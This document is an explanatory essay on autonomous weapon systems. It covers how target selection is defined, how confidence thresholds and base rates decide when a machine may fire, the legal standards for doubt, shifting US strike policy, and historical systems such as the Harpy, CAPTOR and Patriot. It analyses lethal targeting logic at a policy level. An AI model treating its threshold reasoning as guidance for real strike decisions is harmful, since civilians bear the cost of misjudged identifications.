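# When machines may select and fire on targets: the criteria, the arguments and the role of public overestimation

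## What does it mean for a machine to select and fire on a target?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Armed forces have let machines choose and attack some targets for more than eighty years. The best-known modern example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the United States Navy put into service in 1980 and that more than twenty other countries have since adopted. It searches for incoming missiles, tracks them, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. The international lawyer Aurel Sari observes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that armed forces have so far used such weapons mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning is widening the range of both targets and places.

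Every force that uses these weapons sets engagement criteria, the conditions that must hold before the machine may fire. Governments disagree about what the criteria should be. Part of the disagreement is about two factual questions, how well machines tell a target from something else and how well the people who buy and use the machines think they do.

### From detection to attack

When a target appears during an operation, NATO forces follow six main steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a drone's camera passes over a vehicle parked under trees. Finding it means noticing that something is there. Fixing it means working out where it is and what it appears to be, such as a rocket launcher or a lorry. Tracking it means keeping it in view, so that the forces attack the same object they identified. In the "target" step, someone with the authority to approve an attack checks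 the rules of engagement, estimates the harm to anyone nearby, and decides whether to go ahead. If they approve, the weapon fires, and someone assesses what it hit.

Targets that planners know about beforehand go through a slower process. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, first approves the kinds of target that staff may consider. Analysts then locate and describe candidates and enter them on a list. Reviewers test the intelligence behind each one and ask whether it is a lawful military objective. Some candidates go forward, some with restrictions, and others are put on a no-strike list. The commander ranks the remaining candidates and approves a final list. The crew carrying out the attack must still confirm, by eye or by sensor, that the target matches its description on the list.

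Sari concludes from this that selecting a target means repeatedly narrowing down candidates, with no single moment of choice. Political, military, legal and practical filters each remove some candidates, and in principle a machine could apply any one filter while people apply the others. We therefore don't learn much from being told that "a human selected the target" unless we know which filter the human applied.

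Sari thinks no weapon can do all of it at present. A munition would need something close to the computing power of an intelligence centre, a live connection to the wider network, and the ability to judge whether a source is reliable. Headquarters have more computing power and more time than any munition, but even they automate separate tasks without linking them into one continuous process. A missile sent to fixed coordinates is at the other extreme. It selects nothing, because people chose the target before launching it.

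Autonomous weapons in actual use split target selection between people and the machine. People choose a category, such as a type of rocket launcher, and the weapon searches for members of it. The machine's part is narrow and comes late in the process, but it determines which particular vehicle is attacked. Even if people are right that rocket launchers are fair targets, the weapon can still misidentify a lorry under the trees as a launcher.

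### Classes of weapon, and the "loop"

The most widely cited definitions come from the United States Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy directive that replaced one from 2012. The definitions classify weapons by who picks the particular target. The 2012 directive used the term "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new one drops "human" but still defines an operator as a person.

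A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The system may still track and identify objects, suggest them to the operator, put the chosen ones in order, time the shot and steer itself during the final approach. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so an order to destroy any tank of that model lets the weapon select the targets.

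The distinction can become unclear within minutes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the operator's choice still covers what they hit.

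An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch and stop it but need not approve each shot. The Phalanx is the usual example. The value of being able to stop the weapon depends on how long an engagement lasts and what the operator can see.

Decision-support systems, by contrast, apply no force. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for example, uses image recognition to mark objects in video and satellite images for analysts to look at. At least one person stands between its output and any attack. But Sari cautions that while such software informs a decision that stays open in some uses, in others it leaves the person little to do except confirm.

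Much of the public debate instead uses terms based on a "loop", the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack. With a person *in* the loop, somebody must choose or approve the target before any attack. With a person *on* the loop, the weapon attacks unless somebody stops it. With people *out of* the loop, the weapon attacks without supervision. Just Security notes that the first two correspond roughly to the semi-autonomous and operator-supervised classes.

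| Class | Who picks the particular target | People's role once the system is running | Loop term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-support system | A person, with the software's help | Decide whether to attack at all | In | Project Maven |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | An operator | Choose the target; may lose contact afterwards | In | Switchblade 600 |
| Operator-supervised weapon | The weapon | Watch, and stop it if necessary | On | Phalanx |
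| Autonomous weapon without supervision | The weapon | None required | Out of | Harpy |

A weapon can count as having a person "in the loop" without being under that person's constant control. The Switchblade 600 is an American loitering munition, a drone that can circle while it waits for a target and that destroys itself in the attack. In its earlier versions, an operator flew it and selected the target, but the weapon could continue the pursuit by itself if the radio link failed. The operator was in the loop at the stage that determined the classification, but could have been out of contact at the moment of impact.

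You can't always tell a weapon's class from its hardware. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to fly a whole mission with an operator only on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that in practice the operator still makes the final call on each target. So a drone that could run as an autonomous weapon reportedly runs as a semi-autonomous one, and a change of orders could make it autonomous without any change to the drone.

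### The Harpy, step by step

Israel Aerospace Industries makes the Harpy, a loitering munition for destroying air-defence radars. It dates from the early 1990s, long before the current wave of AI, and it shows that a weapon needs little intelligence in the ordinary sense to select a target.

Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets. They load a library of signatures, the emission patterns that distinguish one type of radar from another. They also set how certain a match must be and mark out an area. They do not need to know where any radar is.

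The weapon then flies to the area and circles, comparing any radar signal it detects with the library. If the signal matches, the Harpy dives on the source without further human approval. If the radar goes silent before impact, it breaks off the attack. According to one account that Sari cites, it can search for two and a half hours, and during that time the people who launched it may not know which radar it will strike, if any.

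Like the Harpy, the American HARM missile homes on radar emissions. Ordinarily, an aircrew fires it at a radar they have already found and chosen, and the seeker only improves the aim. The two weapons can destroy the same radar by sensing the same kind of signal, but they fall into different classes because of what the people firing them knew at the time. The boundary between these classes is not sharp. Sari notes that a homing missile starts to resemble the Harpy once its users widen the release settings so that the seeker may attack any target of a given type within a search area. A mine reacts to whatever sets it off without comparing it to anything, which is one reason most definitions exclude mines.

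Sari places the Harpy at the conservative end of autonomous weapons for two reasons. First, it detects a hostile radar's emission, which is the same feature that makes the radar a target. Second, it strikes as soon as it has a match, so it does not have to track one object among many over time.

Sari's example of a weapon that identifies targets from images is based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb. The aircrew normally assigns each bomb its target. In Sari's example, a similar weapon is instead set to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown. It would have to recognise them by learned visual features that stand in for the legal category, rank them if it found several, and track the chosen one until it struck. Its reliability would depend on how well those features distinguished these targets from other objects.

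The Harpy compares the signal it detects with a library of signals, so it cannot detect people standing next to the antenna, even when the match is perfect. Their protection has to come from elsewhere, mainly from the choice of where and when to use the weapon.

### Why the definition is in dispute

States have reason to argue for a definition that excludes weapons they own or plan to build, because the definition determines which weapons a rule covers. Wyatt's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* reports that China endorsed a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons in April 2018, which campaigners at first took for a victory. China's definition, however, covered only weapons that carry a lethal payload, act without human control through an entire task, cannot be switched off, kill regardless of circumstances, and keep learning in ways that exceed human expectations. The Phalanx gun falls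 outside this definition because an operator can override it, and hardly any armed force would want a weapon that met it. The British definition of 2011 was similarly hard to meet, since it required a machine to understand "higher level intent and direction".

In the Geneva talks on these weapons, some delegations have warned that a broad definition would cover homing missiles that armed forces already use lawfully. Others fear that a narrow definition would leave a loophole. The June 2026 draft covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage" a target. Because a system must do all three, a weapon might fall outside the rules if a person merely rubber-stamps the machine's proposals. Both worries are reasonable, and the second becomes more serious as software does more of the proposing.

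In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington argue that the definition should cover any software that selects targets and directs weapons against them without an operator, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. This conflicts less than it may seem to with the view of Sari, who keeps decision-support systems and weapons apart. Both views would exclude software like Maven when an analyst stands between it and the attack. If the analyst is removed and the software is connected to the drones, the whole arrangement selects and engages targets. The Geneva draft already allows for this, because it describes a combination of weapons and "functionally integrated technological components", and the selection may happen in any of them.

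### The five parts of a threshold

The labels are unsettled, and a single order can change a drone's class, so it is more useful to ask exactly what a weapon's users have allowed it to do. The answer has five parts.

One factor is the kind of target. A Harpy attacks radars that match its library of hostile ones, and a Phalanx attacks incoming missiles and aircraft. Another factor is where and for how long the weapon operates. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the laws of war, holds that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it runs. Sari argues that no one can complete that judgment before there is a particular target. Even so, place and duration matter, because a person can foresee far more about an empty stretch of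 sea in the next ten minutes than about a town over the next two days. American policy calls for weapons that finish an engagement within the time and area their commanders intended, and that otherwise stop or get further input from the operator before continuing.

Another part is the certainty required, or how good a match must be before the weapon treats an object as a target. People set this threshold for the Harpy before launch, and the machine applies it. The human role is whether a person approves each attack, watches with the power to stop it, or does neither. The last part is who must approve the weapon before a force may develop or field it. In the United States, senior Pentagon officials must approve some autonomous weapons at both stages, but certain supervised defensive systems do not need this approval.

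A force can relax one restriction on a weapon if it keeps others strict. A ship's crew can let a Phalanx fire without approving each shot because the gun attacks fast-moving objects that are closing on the ship, and few civilian craft behave like that in a war zone at sea. If a weapon could fire as freely over a road with both military and civilian traffic, restrictions on target and place would do little to protect civilians. Their safety would depend almost entirely on the system's confidence in its identification of a target and on whether that confidence is justified.

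## How certain must an identification be before firing?

A machine that judges whether an object is a target can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is when it attacks something harmless, such as the lorry under the trees. A miss is when it passes over a real target, such as a rocket launcher, which may then fire on the people the machine should have protected.

Recognition software usually gives each object a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles a target. The users set a confidence threshold, and the weapon treats anything that scores above it as a target. In practice, no threshold picks out every target and nothing else, because the scores of targets and other objects overlap. A launcher under a camouflage net might score 0.6, while a lorry with a long pipe on its back might score 0.7. With the threshold at 0.5 the weapon attacks both, and at 0.8 it attacks neither.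 Hitting only the launcher takes a better sensor, better software or more time to observe.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Where to set the threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that an object is a real target, *B* the gain from hitting a real target, and *C* the harm of hitting a wrong one. Count holding fire as zero. Firing brings *B* with probability *p* and costs *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it is worth

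*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

Firing beats holding fire when this is greater than zero, which happens when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If hitting a wrong object is 9 times as bad as hitting a real target is good, the probability that the identification is correct must be at least 0.90 before firing. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. If the harm and the benefit are equal, the threshold is 0.5.

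A warship's radar might show something small and fast heading straight for the ship. A missile could kill much of the crew, so *B* is very large. If the object is a decoy, firing would waste only some ammunition. But it could also be a friendly aircraft, like the two that American Patriot missile batteries shot down in Iraq in 2003. If *B* is four times *C*, averaged over everything the object might be, the threshold is 0.2. The ship should then fire if the probability that the object is a missile is above 0.2, even if it is probably something else.

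A drone searching for a launcher in a town is in a different position. The launcher may be parked and idle, and the drone may get another chance at it tomorrow. If the drone misidentifies its target, it may hit a bus, so *C* could easily be 99 times *B* or more.

The formula compares firing now with not firing, and leaves out the option of looking for longer. The ship has only seconds, but the drone may have half an hour, in which another angle or a second sensor could change *p* substantially. The formula also omits harm to people standing next to a real target, unless someone subtracts it from *B*. Two commanders who agree on every fact can still reach different thresholds because they weigh a civilian's death differently.

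### Why most matches can be wrong

To use the formula, a commander needs to know how likely a particular match is to be right. The software's accuracy figures alone don't give that probability.

Suppose a drone searches an area with 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them military. Its software detects 95% of military vehicles and misreads 1% of civilian ones as military. (These rates are invented, and the measured accuracy of real systems varies with conditions.) The drone finds 19 of the 20 military vehicles and misreads about 10 of the 980 civilian ones. Only 19 of its 29 matches (66%) are right, so a weapon that attacked every match would hit a civilian vehicle about a third of the time.

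The reason is the base rate, the share of real targets among the objects the system examines. When civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 49 to 1, even a small error rate produces many false positives. In a second area where 200 of the 1,000 vehicles were military, the same software would find 190 of them and misread 8 of the 800 civilian ones, so 96% of its matches would be right. If the required certainty were 0.90, the drone could attack its matches in the second area but not in the first.

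In general, if *r* is the base rate, *d* the share of real targets that the system detects and *f* the share of other objects that it misreads, the probability that a match is right is

*p* = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

Users can raise the threshold. Suppose a stricter setting detects 80% of military vehicles and misreads 0.2% of civilian ones as military. In the area with 20 military vehicles, the drone now finds 16 and misreads about 2 civilian vehicles, so 89% of its matches are right. But it misses 4 targets instead of 1.

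To reach 99% while still finding 19, the software could misidentify at most about one civilian vehicle in 5,000. Even testing for such a low error rate is hard, because the software would have to identify some 15,000 civilian vehicles in a row correctly before testers could be 95% confident that it had met that standard.

Finding or creating a place with few civilians is often easier than improving the software that identifies targets. On a road that civilians have left, nearly everything is military, so a mediocre recogniser is good enough. Militaries have mostly used this approach so far. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), notes that armed forces sometimes put up barriers to keep civilians out.

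### What a score of 0.9 means

A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right only if the system is well calibrated, that is, if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To check this, testers collect the objects that the system scored at about 0.9 and count how many are real targets. If 90 out of 100 are, the score is accurate. If only 70 are, the system is overconfident, and a commander who asks for 90% certainty is getting 70%.

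Confidence scores can mislead. Developers train the software to tell kinds of object apart, and the score it gives an answer may not match how often such answers are right. Dust, snow, fresh paint or an enemy's decoys can also produce images unlike anything in the training data, and the software may score them as highly as familiar ones.

A change in the base rate can spoil the calibration even if the vehicles look exactly as they did in testing. Suppose testers calibrate the system on images in which half the vehicles are military. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that a vehicle is military. Since the two kinds were equally common in testing, a military vehicle must be nine times as likely as a civilian one to score 0.9. In the area with 20 military vehicles in 1,000, the odds that a given vehicle is military are 1 to 49 before the system processes its image. A score of 0.9 multiplies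 those odds by nine, to 9 to 49. This is a probability of about 16%, so more than four in five of the vehicles that score 0.9 there will be civilian.

Users could correct for this if they knew the base rate. In war they often have to guess it, and the enemy can change it by moving.

Good calibration doesn't make a system useful either. A program that gave every vehicle in that area a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish a tank from a tractor.

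### The law on doubt

The laws of war don't set a minimum probability that a target has been correctly identified. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the modern rules on attacks, anyone who plans or orders an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but the duty also binds states as customary law.

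Sari divides the duty into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the object legally counts as a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. Attackers must do what is feasible, but they don't have to succeed. The negotiators rejected a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" a correct identification. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the danger to soldiers who would have to go closer for a better look. The law therefore requires attackers to look for longer when that is feasible, an option the formula leaves out.

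If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to presume that they are. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes. Neither article specifies how much doubt is needed for the presumption to apply, and the answers that Sari collects differ widely.

| Who set the standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary (1987) | Even "slight doubt" obliges the attacker to seek more information |
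| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is a military objective |
| Norway | The target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| United Kingdom | Only "substantial doubt" gives a person the benefit of the presumption |
| United States | An honest belief in good faith, beyond "mere speculation" |

Only the Norwegian standard converts directly into a number, 0.5. Many lawyers reject the "slight doubt" standard as unrealistic, because intelligence in war is rarely complete.

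From 2015 the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that there was any presumption of civilian status. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* recounts the manual's reason, which was that a presumption would demand more certainty than "the realities of war" allow. Critics replied that the law had never demanded complete certainty. Lawfare noted that no authority or scholar claimed that any doubt at all bars an attack, but that some levels of doubt above mere speculation are still too high for a decision in good faith. In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position and told decision-makers to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

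A court reviewing an attack asks whether the attacker's belief was reasonable. In the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, the appeal judges asked in 2019 whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the object was contributing to military action. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article defending the legality of autonomous weapons, traces this approach to a war crimes trial after the Second World War. It concludes that the law expects less of a pilot than of an infantryman clearing a trench, because the infantryman can see and hear that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight and the pilot overhead can't.

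Applied to machines, this standard could reward poor sensors, since an attacker whose weapon detects little could claim that few precautions were feasible. The ICRC's position would largely prevent this. It argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. The argument is persuasive because Article 57 also applies to the choice of weapon.

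Armed forces apply these rules through a procedure called positive identification. NATO defines it as recognising a target from its observed characteristics with "reasonable certainty" that this specific object is a valid military objective. But Sari cites the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof's observation that a crew may formally make a positive identification from a single intelligence source, even if that source doesn't show whether the object is a lawful target.

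### "Near certainty" in American policy

The United States has sometimes set itself a stricter standard than the law requires. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) governed drone strikes and raids outside "areas of active hostilities", or recognised war zones. PBS reported that it required "near certainty" that the terrorist target was present and that the strike would not kill or injure noncombatants. Only the first requirement concerns identification, since the second protects bystanders even when the target is correctly identified.

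President Trump replaced these rules with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), which still required "near certainty" that noncombatants would not be harmed. Censors blacked out how certain officials had to be that the target was present, so the public cannot tell whether that standard changed. The rules also let agencies propose variations. According to Common Dreams (2021), some exceptions kept "near certainty" that women and children would not be harmed but accepted "reasonable certainty" for civilian men.

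In October 2022 President Biden restored both requirements, as Just Security described. Kokotakis (2023) reported that the new rules required the president's permission for strikes on suspected militants and covered every country except Iraq and Syria.

They lasted little more than two years. President Trump rescinded them on 30 January 2025 and brought back the 2017 rules, which have been the framework since then, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). On paper, therefore, strikes on terrorist targets still require "near certainty" about bystanders, subject to exceptions.

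Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reported that the administration had lowered the level of authority needed for lethal force, broadened the categories of target and ended a Pentagon programme to reduce civilian harm. The programme's methods included mapping in real time where civilians were, and planners need that kind of information to estimate a base rate. Human Rights Watch (2026) added that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had abolished the "civilian environment teams" and replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

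The rules for strikes on terrorists are separate from the rules of engagement for a war, but the tone was similar. On 2 March 2026, at a briefing on the American operation against Iran, Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement". *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) contrasts this remark with the purpose of such rules, which is to tie decisions about force to law and strategy.

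*U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, not counting deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. We can't tell from this count how many of these people would have lived under the earlier rules, because it depends on how much the United States fought as well as how carefully. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, reported that some senior officers had advised against ending the civilian-protection programme, and that the Pentagon might partly restore it.

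### Whether the law should name a number

"Near certainty" and "reasonable certainty" are imprecise. One officer might take "reasonable certainty" to mean 70% and another 95%, and neither would be misreading the words. *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), by the American legal scholar Adil Haque, examines how sure a soldier must be before killing, and Haque returned to the question in a 2017 book. Sari finds in Haque's work, and in that of several other lawyers, the idea that the required certainty should vary with what is at stake, as it does in the threshold formula.

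Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, two specialists in the law of targeting, argued in 2019 against looking for any fixed threshold, and Sari agrees. A single figure for all attacks would be too strict for the ship and too lax for the drone over the town. Soldiers also have no way to measure their certainty as a percentage, so a legal figure might only encourage them to invent one afterwards.

The ICRC doubts that numbers can capture the judgment of whether a target is lawful at all. It gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them, he keeps his protection from attack, but if he means to help the enemy, he loses it while he is taking part in hostilities. A camera would record the same actions in both cases. This is a strong argument against letting a machine judge people by their behaviour, but a weaker one for tanks and radars, whose military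 character doesn't depend on anyone's intent.

A sliding scale can set the threshold too low. If *B* is large enough, the formula permits an attack on someone who is probably a civilian. A threshold of 0.2 is tolerable for the ship if the other four objects in five are decoys, but few people would accept it if those four were families in cars, however valuable the fifth target. Norway's standard rules this out by requiring that the target be more likely than not lawful. One can combine the two ideas by setting a floor that no military advantage can lower and a threshold that rises above it as the stakes for civilians rise.

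For machines, the choice of whether to use a number is largely settled, because a weapon that compares scores with a threshold already uses one, even if no lawyer has seen it. Sari argues that a machine can even apply the presumption of civilian status, by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below the set level. The legal question is then whether a reasonable commander would have accepted that level. The commander can't judge that from the score alone and also needs evidence that the system is calibrated for the place where it will operate.

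### When verification must be complete

The ICRC and Sari disagree about when an attacker must finish verifying a target that a machine picks. The ICRC holds that only people may decide whether an attack is lawful and that, because nobody intervenes once an autonomous weapon is active, they must decide before activating it. It therefore treats each attack as starting at activation, and points out that a treaty on mines likewise applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine.

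The ICRC thinks users can judge every possible strike in advance only if the weapon's targets and use are tightly limited. In its view, the weapon should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and never people. It should operate in a small area, for a short time, with no civilians present.

Sari replies that Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", which means actual objects. At activation the weapon hasn't found one, so there is nothing yet to verify, and the duty to verify continues until there is. Proportionality can't be judged at activation either, because nobody can estimate the harm to bystanders without knowing where the target is. He adds that the ICRC's premise that only people may make these judgments would make every autonomous weapon illegal, because people can't complete them before the weapon has found an object. Some scholars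 accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not.

The vehicle example suggests that the two sides are describing different judgments. Before launch, a commander can estimate that 96% of the matches in an area will be right, but nobody can know then whether a particular match an hour later will be one of the other 4%. The estimate can also go out of date. If the military column drives off and civilian traffic takes its place, the figure can fall from 96% to 66% with no change to the weapon. An attacker needs a sound estimate before launch and a sound check on each object afterwards.

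The ICRC regards activating a weapon against military vehicles as an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected" to trigger it. On a strict reading, this rules out even the launch with 96% of matches right, because the commander expects eight mistakes. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* disagrees in a similar case, where anti-tank weapons may mistake civilian construction vehicles for armour. It argues that the attack could still be lawful if destroying the armour is critical, no more discriminating weapon is available and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the military advantage. This test gives commanders more freedom, but they can apply it honestly only if they have some idea how many false positives to expect.

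The ICRC and Sari differ less in practice than in their legal arguments. The ICRC also wants attackers to keep their information up to date, including during the attack where feasible, and to be able to switch the weapon off. Sari accepts that a person must normally verify a target if they could feasibly do so with more confidence than the machine. They disagree about whether a machine may make the final check when no person can make it in time. Sari would allow this if the machine can verify targets well enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

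He sees two alternatives. The weapon can send what it has found back to an operator, which slows the attack, or its designers can program it to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. Breaking off requires less advanced technology, but a weapon that did so every time would be of little use in a town.

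## Which machines were allowed to fire on their own before 2012, and on what terms?

Long before weapons carried computers, sea mines attacked ships without a person choosing each target. A contact mine explodes when any hull touches it, whether the ship is a battleship or a ferry. The governments that met at The Hague in 1907 could not require a mine to identify its target with a given degree of certainty, so they limited where and for how long it could stay dangerous.

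Their treaty, Hague Convention VIII, begins by stating that they could not ban such mines outright. The text that the U.S. State Department publishes requires a drifting mine to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it. A moored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed. States may not lay mines off an enemy's coast solely to stop merchant ships. If they stop watching a minefield, they must warn shipping as soon as military needs allow, and after the war they must do their utmost to clear it. The rules on drifting mines, broken moorings and stray torpedoes rest on the same idea, that a weapon should stop being dangerous once the people who released it no longer know where it is.

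The treaty had large gaps. A state could escape the ban on mining against commerce by naming any second purpose, and none of the rules applied unless every state in the war had joined. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal study of the treaty, concludes that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since. The treaty also did not cover influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism or noise without contact. Even so, the study finds that the treaty influenced the customary law on sea mines.

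### Weapons that looked for a ship

In 1943 the German navy introduced the Zaunkönig, or Wren, a torpedo that could steer itself towards a ship. It ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on two underwater microphones, which picked up the noise of a propeller and guided the torpedo to it. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, stress that submarine crews found a ship and aimed at it, rather than firing the torpedo into the open ocean to search for one. On this view a person selected the target and the microphones corrected the aim.

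That description fits a lone ship better than a convoy, where the noise could draw the torpedo to a ship that nobody had aimed at. If this counts as selecting a target, autonomous weapons date to the Second World War. Scharre and Horowitz resist that reading, which would also class modern homing missiles as autonomous weapons.

The American CAPTOR mine, short for "encapsulated torpedo", did not need anyone to aim it. It was placed in deep water, and when its sensors detected a submarine, a capsule opened and released a torpedo that pursued it. The people who laid the mine knew where it was, but not which vessel it would attack or when. Scharre and Horowitz therefore think this kind of mine has more in common with a loitering munition than with an ordinary mine. The United States has retired its CAPTOR mines, but in 2015 Scharre and Horowitz listed a similar Russian design, the PMK-2, as still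 in service with Russia and China.

In the 1980s the United States Navy also had a version of the Tomahawk missile that flew to an area of sea and searched it for ships. Nobody could see what it found or call it off. The navy withdrew it in the 1990s. Scharre and Horowitz give no reason, but a common explanation is that officers were not confident about what it would hit. A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes 20 minutes to cover 300 kilometres. In that time a warship sailing at 30 knots can move more than 18 kilometres, and a merchant ship may have taken its place.

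Two other American projects, one to hunt tanks and one to hunt radars, never reached the armed forces. By 2015, Scharre and Horowitz could find only one loitering munition in operation, the Israeli Harpy.

### Weapons that defended a ship or a base

Armed forces were much more willing to let machines fire in self-defence, as the Phalanx gun does for ships. Similar weapons on land shoot down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, and some armoured vehicles carry small launchers that destroy incoming rockets. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing supervised systems of this kind.

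Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that an operator supervising the weapon may be too slow to prevent a wrong shot, but could still prevent the next one. The operator also sits on the same ship or base as the weapon, and can disable it by hand if its software fails or an enemy hacks it.

Aegis, the system that defends many American warships, combines a powerful radar, computers and long-range missiles. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how much of the work its crew can hand over to the computer. Sailors can identify each radar contact themselves or let the computer label it friendly, unknown or hostile. The computer uses the contact's position, speed and course and its reply to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio signal that asks an aircraft for a coded answer. In Auto SM mode, the computer picks out threats and the sailors decide whether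 to fire. In Auto-Special mode, the computer fires at anything that meets preset conditions unless somebody stops it.

The United States Army's Patriot air-defence system has almost the same range of settings as the navy's system. The navy assigned several trained sailors to identify a contact, even when the computer could do it, whereas army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default.

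| Weapon | What it could attack | Where and for how long | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact mine | Any vessel that touched it | Where it lay, until someone cleared it or it became harmless | Nobody |
| Wren torpedo | A ship the crew had aimed at, or a noisier one nearby | Along one short run | Nobody |
| CAPTOR mine | Submarines | Around its mooring, for as long as it stayed active | Nobody |
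| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | Ships | An area of open sea, for one flight | Nobody |
| Phalanx gun | Missiles and aircraft closing on the ship | Close to the ship, while in automatic | The ship's crew |
| Aegis in Auto-Special | Contacts that met preset conditions | Within missile range of the ship, while in that setting | The ship's crew |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Contacts that its computer classed as threats | Within missile range of the battery, while in that mode | The battery's crew |

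### The unwritten rule

No government had set general terms for using these weapons, but the terms for each were similar. The defensive systems attacked objects, not people. They operated mostly where there was little civilian traffic, against threats that left too little time for a human decision, and with a supervisor present.

CAPTOR and the Tomahawk had no supervisor, and their users couldn't justify this by a lack of time, since nobody was under attack when they released the weapon. The two weapons met only the conditions about objects and civilian traffic. Navies gave up supervision where they thought the kind of target and the place would largely protect civilians. The clearest possible exception to the rule about objects was a South Korean sentry gun on the border with the North, which was built to fire at people, though Scharre and Horowitz found that sources disagreed about whether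 it could do so without a person's approval.

No sensor of the time could reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, so armed forces may have kept to easy targets because of technical limits rather than restraint. The record is good evidence that militaries found automatic fire acceptable under these conditions, but it shows little about what they would accept once machines could recognise more.

Part of the rule did appear in American law. A 1987 statute barred spending on certain defences against long-range missiles if they could open fire without "affirmative human decision". Patriot and similar systems came under a comparable requirement for "positive human control", according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes that nobody ever clearly defined the requirement, and that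 officials would treat it as met when there was little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

### A computer program from another war

Patriot nominally met most of the conditions. It fired at objects, the missiles it faced left little time to respond, and a crew sat at the controls. But in the 2003 Iraq war, it operated in an area where many friendly aircraft were flying.

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, the contractor's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been hostile, and a single missed warhead could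 have destroyed a city. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among aircraft of all kinds. In terms of the threshold formula, its automatic mode was suited to a much larger *B* and a much higher base rate than Patriot's own.

The army knew at first that Patriot's automatic mode was unsuitable, and it instructed crews not to use it when the system entered service in 1984. Early studies that Hawley worked on had found the program "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases.

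The army changed its mind during the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles came in too fast for an operator to handle each step, so crews switched Patriot to automatic mode. Outside scientists later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit, and there were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley writes that the army nevertheless came home "very full of itself" about the system. In 1992 he drafted a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode, but it had no effect. The army then reduced the training and experience of its crews.

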